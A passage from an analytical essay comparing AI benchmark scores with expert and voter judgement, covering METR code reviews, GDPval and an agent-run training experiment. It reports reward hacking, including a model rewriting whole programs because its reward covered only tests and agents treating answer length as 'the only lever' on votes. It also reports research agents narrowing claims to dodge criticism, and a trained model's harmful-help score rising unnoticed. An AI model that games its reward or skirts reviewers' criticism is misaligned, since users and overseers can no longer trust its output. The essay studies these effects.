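The result on quality also rests on just 30 excerpts from fine-tuned models, one for each author. The researchers compared each with three human excerpts. Before anyone judged the AI excerpts, the researchers had GPT-4o correct their grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies. In rare cases they also regenerated an excerpt that had left out part of the content or repeated the author's words. These steps probably helped a little, but they are unlikely to account for the whole change, since for 28 of the 30 authors the two groups of readers combined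 chose the AI excerpt for quality more than half the time.

This is helpful but indirect evidence for the weak-signal explanation. Chakrabarty and colleagues replaced human choices with examples of excellent writing, so they changed both the training method and the source of taste. Their result would look much the same if OpenAI had an excellent reward model for prose but gave it too little weight, which would be neglect rather than a weak signal. Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison is more direct because they changed only the reward model. Creative writing scores fell with the weaker one, although a language model gave those scores.

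A better test would train two copies of one model with the same method, one on lay readers' choices and the other on MFA writers' choices, and have both groups compare the copies' writing blind. If both groups preferred the copy trained on MFA writers' choices, it would be worth paying for expert judges. If each group preferred the copy trained on its own choices, developers would have to decide whose taste to serve, however good their reward models became.

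### Human readers in 2026

In March 2026 the New York Times ran a blind quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and by AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% preferred the AI text, and regard this as independent support for their findings. It fits their result of 57% for lay readers and prompted models. But people who choose to take a newspaper quiz aren't a random sample of readers, and we can't tell from the overall figure whether the trained writers among them disagreed with the rest.

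The original experiment used models from 2024, so its 27% figure for prompted models may be out of date. If MFA writers now chose a prompted model's prose about half the time, developers would have solved much of the problem without training on individual authors. Every's verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra makes that seem doubtful, at least for OpenAI.

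## Code that passes tests and is still rejected

Code allows a closer comparison between tests and human judgement than short stories do, because a program can test a piece of code and an expert can read the same piece and decide whether to use it. If the two verdicts differ, a difference in tasks can't be the reason.

In open-source software projects, a contributor proposes a change, called a pull request, and one of the project's maintainers (the programmers responsible for it) either merges it into the shared code or sends it back. Most projects keep tests for their code, and coding benchmarks reuse these tests to grade a model's work.

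### Eighteen tasks from 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a small comparison of this kind. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wanted to explain why experienced programmers in its own trial had, surprisingly, worked more slowly with AI tools. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The projects' own programmers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average, and had written the tests for their own solutions. Claude couldn't see these tests, and METR discarded runs in which Claude had found the human solution online.

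Claude's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed one run from each of 15 tasks for five kinds of fault. It judged none of the 15 fit to merge without changes, not even the four that had passed every test.

| Fault | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
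| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Errors of formatting or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults of quality, such as long-winded or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

Four runs is a small sample. Even if half of Claude's passing changes were fit to merge, METR would have drawn four unfit ones about one time in 16.

METR estimated that a programmer would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. Each of these repairs would take at least 15 minutes. The average for all 15 changes was 42 minutes. A rejected change could still save time if a programmer could find its faults quickly. The estimates are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original solutions.

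Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and METR ran it with basic tools, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. Both projects are also large and unusually strict, and most of these faults wouldn't matter to someone writing a script to rename holiday photos.

### A correct function that a maintainer would send back

One task was to write a function that returns part of a text without splitting a visible character. JavaScript stores an emoji of a family of four as 11 units, and its built-in command can split the emoji between those units. Positions are counted from 0, so if the text is a flower, a pizza and a pointing hand emoji, the new function should return the pizza when told to start at position 1 and stop before position 2.

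The human author wrote 26 tests, which cover empty text, positions beyond the end, Hindi and Chinese words, and emojis with different skin tones. Claude's function passed them, and METR considered it functionally identical to the human one. The function still had four of the five faults. Claude hadn't written adequate tests or documentation and had made formatting errors. It had also added unnecessary input checks and written its own code for counting characters, although the library already had a function for that.

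A maintainer has good reason to object to the duplicate. Someone who later finds a mistake in how the library counts characters will correct the shared function and may not know that a second version exists. Tests of the new function's output can't reveal this problem, because the output is correct. METR put the repair time at 15 minutes.

### Maintainers review SWE-bench solutions

SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the best-known coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems reported in 12 Python projects. A model's change passes if the project's tests then succeed. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, 265 of which had passed.

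METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. It asked them to review as they normally would, but without the project's automatic checks, and to ignore missing tests. Ignoring missing tests favoured the models, because that was the most common fault among the passing runs of 2025.

METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of problems and that the maintainers would have merged a solution to about 21%. The maintainers therefore rejected roughly 63% of the AI changes that had passed.

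The 63% overstates the gap. METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had actually merged, and they accepted only 68% of those. To allow for this strictness, METR divides the models' acceptance rate by the human one:

0.37 / 0.68 ≈ 0.54

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers would reject about 46% of the AI changes that passed, which METR describes as roughly half. The baseline is based on 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which METR's intervals don't include. With that uncertainty included, the adjusted rejection rate could be anywhere from a third to a little over half.

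The human changes also had an advantage because their authors had usually revised them in response to comments before the project merged them, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and suspects that better instructions would fix many of the faults.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some rejections were only about quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. In others, the maintainers found that the change broke something else or didn't solve the reported problem, although it had passed the tests. The judge-limit explanation doesn't fit the second group, because the maintainers found errors that the tests had missed.

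The reasons also varied by model. METR found GPT-5 much weaker on code quality than the Claude models, although it passed the tests about as often as the best of them. METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measuring length by how long the task would take a person:

| Model | Changes that passed | Task length, judged by tests | Task length, judged by maintainers |
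|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties with the oldest model in the maintainers' verdicts. METR warns that the exact lengths are unstable, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the estimates extend beyond that range. The large difference between the last two columns is METR's firmest result here.

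It is less clear whether the gap is growing. On the adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counts only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the study doesn't show how current models would do.

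Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so a different solution that works equally well may fail them. METR looked for such cases among 27 problems and found one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Tests that are too strict make a model's score too low, so they can't explain why maintainers rejected changes that had passed.

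### How far programmers agree

The maintainers sent back about a third of the human changes, but on average they rated those changes 90% of the way to something they would merge. Part of any rejection rate therefore comes from disagreement over small final corrections, so METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer considered it at least 80% finished. About 85% of the human changes met that standard. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, so disagreement over small corrections doesn't explain most of the gap.

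Programmers disagree more openly about code when both versions work. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 experts compared 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differed in one respect, such as the number of comments or how far the code was divided into separate functions. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). In one pair, which calculates Fibonacci numbers, the first version has few comments and the second has a comment on almost every step. The ratings were 5, 1 and 1, so one expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version and the other two preferred the version with few comments. Training could not make a model satisfy all three with the same code.

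### Professional work beyond code

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work, extended expert review to 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from their own jobs and supplied finished work for each. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabelled human and AI versions, usually spending more than an hour on each comparison.

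Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human version or better. GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, such as calculating correctly and following instructions, while Claude was stronger on layout and appearance. GPT-5 would probably have ranked first on a test of accuracy alone.

Experts most often rejected work by Claude, Gemini and Grok because it didn't fully follow the instructions. They rejected GPT-5's work mainly for its formatting. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. When OpenAI told it to convert each page to an image and inspect the result, the black squares disappeared, the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. GPT-5 could evidently avoid some of these errors but didn't until it was told to check its work.

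When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost to professionals, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in about 23% the second expert thought GPT-5's version was better. Two experts agreed on a comparison 71% of the time, about as often as the trained writers who judged literary excerpts.

Even so, checking and redoing the work uses up most of the time a model saves. A professional needed 404 minutes for an average task, and GPT-5 needed about 4.5. Reviewing the result took an expert 109 minutes. If GPT-5's work is good enough 39% of the time and the expert otherwise starts again, the average time per task is:

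4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 is about 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it this way makes the whole job only 1.12 times as fast. The calculation understates how much time the model could save, because an expert could often correct a weak draft instead of starting again.

Newer models score much higher on GDPval. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If human experts graded these as they did in 2025, models have become much better at work that can't be marked with a simple answer key. But OpenAI created GDPval and advertises its results, so the selection explanation may account for part of its models' rise.

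People complained about how GPT-6.2 Astra handled incomplete instructions, but GDPval's main tasks don't test this. They come with full instructions, and experts rated them well specified about 89% of the time. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, removing hints such as where to find the relevant data. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

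### Research papers that their first authors rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a longer and vaguer task. The researchers behind two unpublished papers supplied each paper's central question but not its findings. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question in a paper fit for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The same researchers then reviewed what it wrote.

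The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

One question was how to detect when new data differ from the data a certain kind of model is suited to. The agent tried six approaches in small experiments, mostly with artificial changes to the data, and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It then spent days writing a paper that argued against the whole idea. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap", since the failure of six approaches doesn't show that others would fail. Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow, even though Kirgis and colleagues had asked the agents to make it more accessible.

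The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured approaches they had taken themselves. Experts also disagree a good deal about research. In two experiments at NeurIPS, separate committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers they both reviewed. Such disagreement is less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2 than a narrow rejection. The sample was only two papers, and some of the researchers disclose that they were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

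Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and saw many of the same failings. The model did find a real dataset with the right kind of change, but it spent its $3,000 in little more than two days, before properly testing its ideas.

### Whether wider tests would close the gap

The partial-test explanation predicts that scores and reviews will move closer together when tests cover more of what reviewers care about. METR's four passing runs from 2025 allow a rough check. Three had formatting or data-type errors, many of which ordinary software can detect. A benchmark that failed runs for those errors would have passed only one. If it had also required adequate tests, it would have passed none, as METR's reviewers did. This agreement is partly circular, because METR called a change mergeable only if it had none of the five faults, but it shows that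 checks for some of the missing qualities are easy to add to a benchmark.

GPT-5 passed about as many SWE-bench problems as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but its code was of lower quality. A benchmark that also measured quality as the maintainers do would have ranked it lower, which is another reason to expect wider tests to help.

Quality is hard to measure that way. A program can check that documentation exists, but it can't easily check whether the documentation is useful. Language models are an obvious substitute for human reviewers, and for GDPval OpenAI trained one that agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the experts' 71% agreement with one another. Mokhova and colleagues had less success with code. They asked 13 models which coding style they preferred, then had them choose between two pieces of code, and the choices often contradicted the stated preferences. Qwen3-8B's choices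 matched its stated preference 90% of the time, but only because it kept choosing the option in the same position. A developer who used such a judge in training would reward answers for their position rather than their quality.

Better tests would also affect training. METR raises the checkable-task explanation, and Damani and colleagues' model is a clear example. It rewrote whole programs because its reward covered only the tests. In such cases, training on a partial test produces the fault and the same test then fails to detect it, so the partial-test and checkable-task explanations are both correct.

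A wider test alone wouldn't have made the research papers acceptable. One of the AI reviewers the agents consulted pointed out, as Nguyen later did, that six failed approaches didn't prove the general claim. The reviewers never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. The agents needed to run new experiments, but they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the reviewers might have rejected good papers too, since there were none among the drafts to test this. But the criticism was right in this case, and the agents still couldn't use it to improve their research.

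## RSI Arena: ten models from one base, tested both ways

Most of the models compared so far came from different companies or different rounds of training, so they differed in knowledge as well as in how they answered. An experiment from October 2026, called RSI Arena, removes most of the difference in knowledge. Huang and colleagues (not the Huang whose team removed votes from Arena's data) had ten AI agents each turn the same base model into an assistant, then compared the ten assistants in tests and in blind human votes. The name refers to recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could develop better AI systems. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether agents can do this kind of training, but the results also show how closely test results match human votes when the models started out identical.

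### Six days of training

The base model, from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The ten agents included GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each had 1,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for 1,000 hours, or the equivalent) and $300 for calls to its own underlying model. The first stage lasted 144 hours, though two agents joined about two days late. Huang and colleagues name each assistant after the agent that trained it. The "Muse-trained model" is therefore a small model that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 trained, and its results are not results for Muse Spark itself.

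The agents knew that unseen tests and human judges would evaluate their work, but not which tests would be used. They therefore had little chance to practise for particular scores, as the selection explanation would require. Huang and colleagues also searched 37 million records in the agents' files and found that no agent had trained on a test set, although some test questions were already in public training data.

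All ten agents began by training the model to imitate public example answers, and six then trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. No final recipe used RLVR, though several agents trained on answers that a program had checked. So the experiment can't test the checkable-task explanation in its usual form.

Using more compute didn't produce a model that people liked better. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, but voters rated its model above two whose trainers had used about 1,000 GPU-hours each.

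### Test scores and votes

The models took 20 tests, 16 of ability and 4 of safety. A language model marked nine of them, so those nine are not objective tests. To put the scores on one scale, Huang and colleagues compared each with two reference points, the untrained base model and the version that NVIDIA had itself trained from it with example answers and reinforcement learning:

progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (NVIDIA version's score − base score)

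On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the base model scored 14.6, NVIDIA's version 66.0 and the Astra-trained model 46.0. The Astra-trained model gained 31.4 of the 51.4 points separating the base model from NVIDIA's version, so its progress was 61%. A model's overall progress is its median progress over 12 of the ability tests. Huang and colleagues left out the other four because the two reference models scored too close together on them for the ratio to mean much.

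People voted for four days, at a conference on language models in San Francisco and online. They wrote their own questions or drew one from a bank, and voted much as people do on Arena. Huang and colleagues discarded votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers. They also added some battles with one off-topic answer to check whether voters were paying attention, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 remained after filtering, and the ratings use the 795 from battles in which the models couldn't search the web.

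| Trained by | Progress | AIME 2026 | Rating without style control | Rating with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 20.0 | 1161 | 1095 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | 6.7 | 983 | 1002 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 6.7 | 1064 | 1024 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 11.2 | 1043 | 1038 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 66.7 | 913 | 938 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | 0.0 | 992 | 1025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 10.4 | 967 | 981 |
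| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 10.0 | 796 | 887 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 0.0 | 962 | 982 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | 0.0 | 936 | 934 |
| NVIDIA (reference) | 100% | 21.7 | 1182 | 1094 |

Huang and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, one takes the difference between each model's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. For progress and unadjusted ratings the total is 44, and with ten models the correlation is:

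1 − 6 × 44 / (10 × 99) = 0.73

With style control, the correlation is 0.72. Models with better test results therefore tended to get better ratings, but ten models are too few to measure the correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

The 0.73 correlation also makes the objective tests look better than it should, because three of the 12 tests behind it are chat tests that a language model marked. Recalculating the medians from the published scores without those three gives a correlation of only 0.53. With ten models, chance could explain that result, as it could any correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65.

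### Which tests came closest to the votes

WildBench and Arena-Hard, two of the chat tests marked by a language model, came closest to the human ranking of the models, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.85. This suggests that such tests can help to estimate quickly what people will like. Arena already publishes automatic scores for new models while human votes accumulate.

But WildBench might agree so well with people partly because its questions come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that also supplied most of the questions in the bank voters could draw from. The agreement could also partly reflect a shared bias, since language models used as judges tend to favor long answers, as people do.

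Some objective tests also correlated well with the votes. The correlation was 0.82 for SciCode, which uses programming problems from scientific research, and 0.77 for GPQA Diamond. So a test with an answer key can still be a good guide to what people prefer.

Competition mathematics was a poor guide. The correlation was 0.10 for AIME 2026 and −0.30 for a second competition, HMMT. Without the Muse-trained model, the AIME correlation rises to about 0.45, while the HMMT correlation remains slightly negative. None of the other nine models solved more than about an eighth of the HMMT problems, so one or two lucky answers could move a model several places.

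### The Muse-trained model

The Muse-trained model had the best AIME score of the ten by a wide margin. It also beat NVIDIA's version, which answered with its reasoning switched off. But it ranked eighth of ten with voters, or ninth without style control.

Muse Spark 1.3 had trained the model on examples that included long chains of mathematical reasoning. The model learned to reason at length, and its correct AIME answers took a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning. The test's limit of 32,768 tokens, with a second attempt at twice that, left room for this, but the voting site's limit was 2,048 tokens.

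In 8.6% of its answers, the model used up its limit in reasoning that the visitor couldn't see. The site then ended the reasoning and had the model give a final answer at once. This could happen, for example, when a visitor asked which of two phone contracts would cost less over three years. Many of the model's other answers were short.

The forced answers can explain only part of its low rating. At 913 without style control, the model would win about 38% of votes against a rival with the average rating of 1000. If it had lost every battle with a forced answer and otherwise done as well as the average model, its share would have been:

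0.914 × 50% = 45.7%

That accounts for about 4 of the 12 points by which it fell short of 50%. Brevity probably explains some of the rest, since its median answer was the second shortest of the ten.

The model wasn't good at tests in general, either. On GPQA Diamond it scored 10.3, lower than the untrained base model, because 1,335 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required last line. In many of these, the model never finished its reasoning. Its progress was 345% on AIME and −8% on GPQA Diamond, so a single test can be very misleading whether or not human judgement is involved.

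This seems to fit the checkable-task explanation, because training on mathematics greatly improved mathematics but people disliked the resulting model. However, the training used imitation, which also caused most of the harm in Huan and colleagues' experiment. A developer using RLVR could penalise overly long reasoning, and a commercial assistant would normally have a higher limit than 2,048 tokens.

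### How much length and lists mattered

The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

A model that writes longer answers may also write better ones, so the style-control weights are more informative. Huang and colleagues estimated them separately for each stage of the experiment. By those weights, an answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival on a single feature, and otherwise equal, would win these shares of the votes:

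| Feature | First stage (95% interval) | Second stage (95% interval) | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 54% (49% to 59%) | 60% (56% to 64%) | 56% |
| List items | 57% (53% to 62%) | 56% (52% to 59%) | 51% |
| Headers | 50% (45% to 54%) | 53% (50% to 56%) | 51% |
| Bold text | 56% (51% to 61%) | 50% (46% to 54%) | 50% |

In the first stage, lists seem to have mattered more than length, whose interval includes an even split.

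The separate weights are unreliable, though. Bold text seemed to matter in the first stage and not at all in the second, while length became more important. The simplest explanation is that long answers usually contain more lists and bold text, which makes the effects hard to separate. Voters may also have changed their minds within a week. The sum of the four weights is much steadier, at 0.68 in the first stage and 0.73 in the second. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features would win about two thirds of the votes in either stage, compared with 58% using Arena's 2024 weights. The comparison with Arena is rough, because a standard deviation is a larger difference on a site where some models write very short answers.

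Style control reduced the spread of the ten models' ratings from 365 points to 208, so more than two fifths of the spread was associated with length and formatting. The top model's expected win rate against the bottom one fell from 89% to 77%. The Astra-trained model still ranked first and the DeepSeek-trained model last.

The length adjustment may also have taken away some deserved points. The DeepSeek-trained model's median answer was 61 tokens, or about 45 words, and a fifth of its answers had fewer than 150 characters. Someone who asks how to prepare for a job interview has good reason to want a longer answer. Even after the adjustment, models that wrote longer answers tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.72. Either the adjustment was too weak, or those models also tended to give better answers.

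### Three more days, with the votes

From 10 to 13 October, each agent continued to train its own model, with a budget of 72 hours, 500 GPU-hours and $150. Each agent received the questions, both answers and the vote from every battle its model had played, which ranged from 213 to 276 battles per model. Nobody told the agents what the votes showed about length or anything else.

People then voted on the new models at a second site. The old and new models never met there, so Huang and colleagues measured improvement by each model's distance from NVIDIA's version, which was on both sites. With style control, eight of the ten models got closer to it or moved further ahead, and the median gain was 28 points. These six models show how differently the changes in length, ratings and test scores combined:

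| Trained by | Median answer, tokens | Rating compared with NVIDIA's version | Change in test progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | +4 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | +1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | −18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | +11 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 335 → 322 | −69 → −83 | +4 |

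DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained its model on the winning answers from its battles, repeated 60 times and mixed with general data. It also gave the model a new system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The model gained 305 points over NVIDIA's version without style control and 172 with it. By Huang and colleagues' own adjustment, length and formatting therefore account for at least 44% of the improvement. The other 172 points may come from more complete answers, or the adjustment may not fully correct for such an extreme change in length.

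Either way, within three days an agent greatly changed how people rated its model but hardly changed the model's test results. This strongly supports the claim that how a model answers affects votes and that training can quickly change how the model answers.

Some agents drew that lesson themselves. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged longer answers. Another used a reward model to choose between versions, although the agent's own check had shown that the reward model predicted votes only about as well as answer length did. This is a small but direct example of the weak-signal explanation, because a developer using such a reward model would learn little about how to improve answers beyond making them longer.

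The Astra-trained model's answers, by contrast, became about 40% shorter, while its test progress rose from 76% to 87%, the best result in either stage. With style control, it stayed level with NVIDIA's version, but without style control it fell from 21 points behind to 93 points behind. In a short extra round of voting, NVIDIA's version won 39 of 65 battles against it and lost 18. A model can evidently improve in tests and still do worse with voters, and the most likely reason here is the shorter answers.

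### How much of the improvement was noise

Step 5 Preview's model gained 98 points although its answers stayed about the same length. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that length isn't the only factor. They are probably right, but this gain is weak evidence. NVIDIA's version joined the voting only on the third day, so its first rating had a wide 95% interval, from 990 to 1200. If the errors in the four ratings involved are independent, the 98-point gain has a margin of error of about 130 points. The DeepSeek-trained model's 172-point gain has a margin of about 140, so it is probably real.

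The same uncertainty affects the finding that eight of the ten models improved. If NVIDIA's version was first rated 28 points too high by chance, the median gain disappears. The lowest-rated models would also tend to rise by chance, since some were probably unlucky the first time, and the three lowest did gain 172, 98 and 60 points.

The votes can't account for all of the real improvement either. The agents had three more days to work as well as new data, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash's model gained 68 points even though the agent didn't train it on its battles.

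Across the ten models, changes in test progress and ratings had a correlation of −0.19. The two may still be related, because with only ten models the true correlation could be as high as 0.5. The median change in test progress was also only 2 points, which left very little improvement for voters to notice.

Much of the MiniMax-trained model's drop in test scores came from formatting, so the two measures may not have moved in opposite directions as clearly as they seem to. In the second stage, 1,435 of its answers on GPQA Diamond lacked the line that the marking program looks for, compared with 80 in the first. Its knowledge of science probably changed little. Objective tests can be as sensitive as voters to the form of an answer, though to different features of it.

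A safety test showed a more serious change in the same model. Its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The voters' rising opinion of the model did not reflect this, and most of them would never have asked the kind of question that reveals it.

### From small models to leading ones

Each agent trained a model only once, so nobody knows whether GPT-6 Astra would produce the best model again or whether Muse Spark would again choose long reasoning. No independent reanalysis seems to have appeared. Conference visitors are also unusual voters, since many work with language models and may have asked questions meant to make a model fail.

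The largest uncertainty is whether the results apply to leading models. Even NVIDIA's version, which scored higher than any of the ten on most tests, is far weaker than models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Several of the agents' models often failed to finish their reasoning or gave one-line replies, and fixing such faults can raise a rating by far more than the 26 points that separated Arena's ten best text models in November. Leading models seldom fail so badly, so the effect of length is probably smaller for them, and making their replies even longer could annoy people.

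Although these models are weak, voters rejected both answers in only 10% of the accepted votes, about the same as the 9% that Gostev found for Arena's 25 best models. The two groups of voters asked different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But if people reject weak and strong models' answers about equally often, they must be asking many questions that are easy enough for a small model, or missing many of its mistakes.
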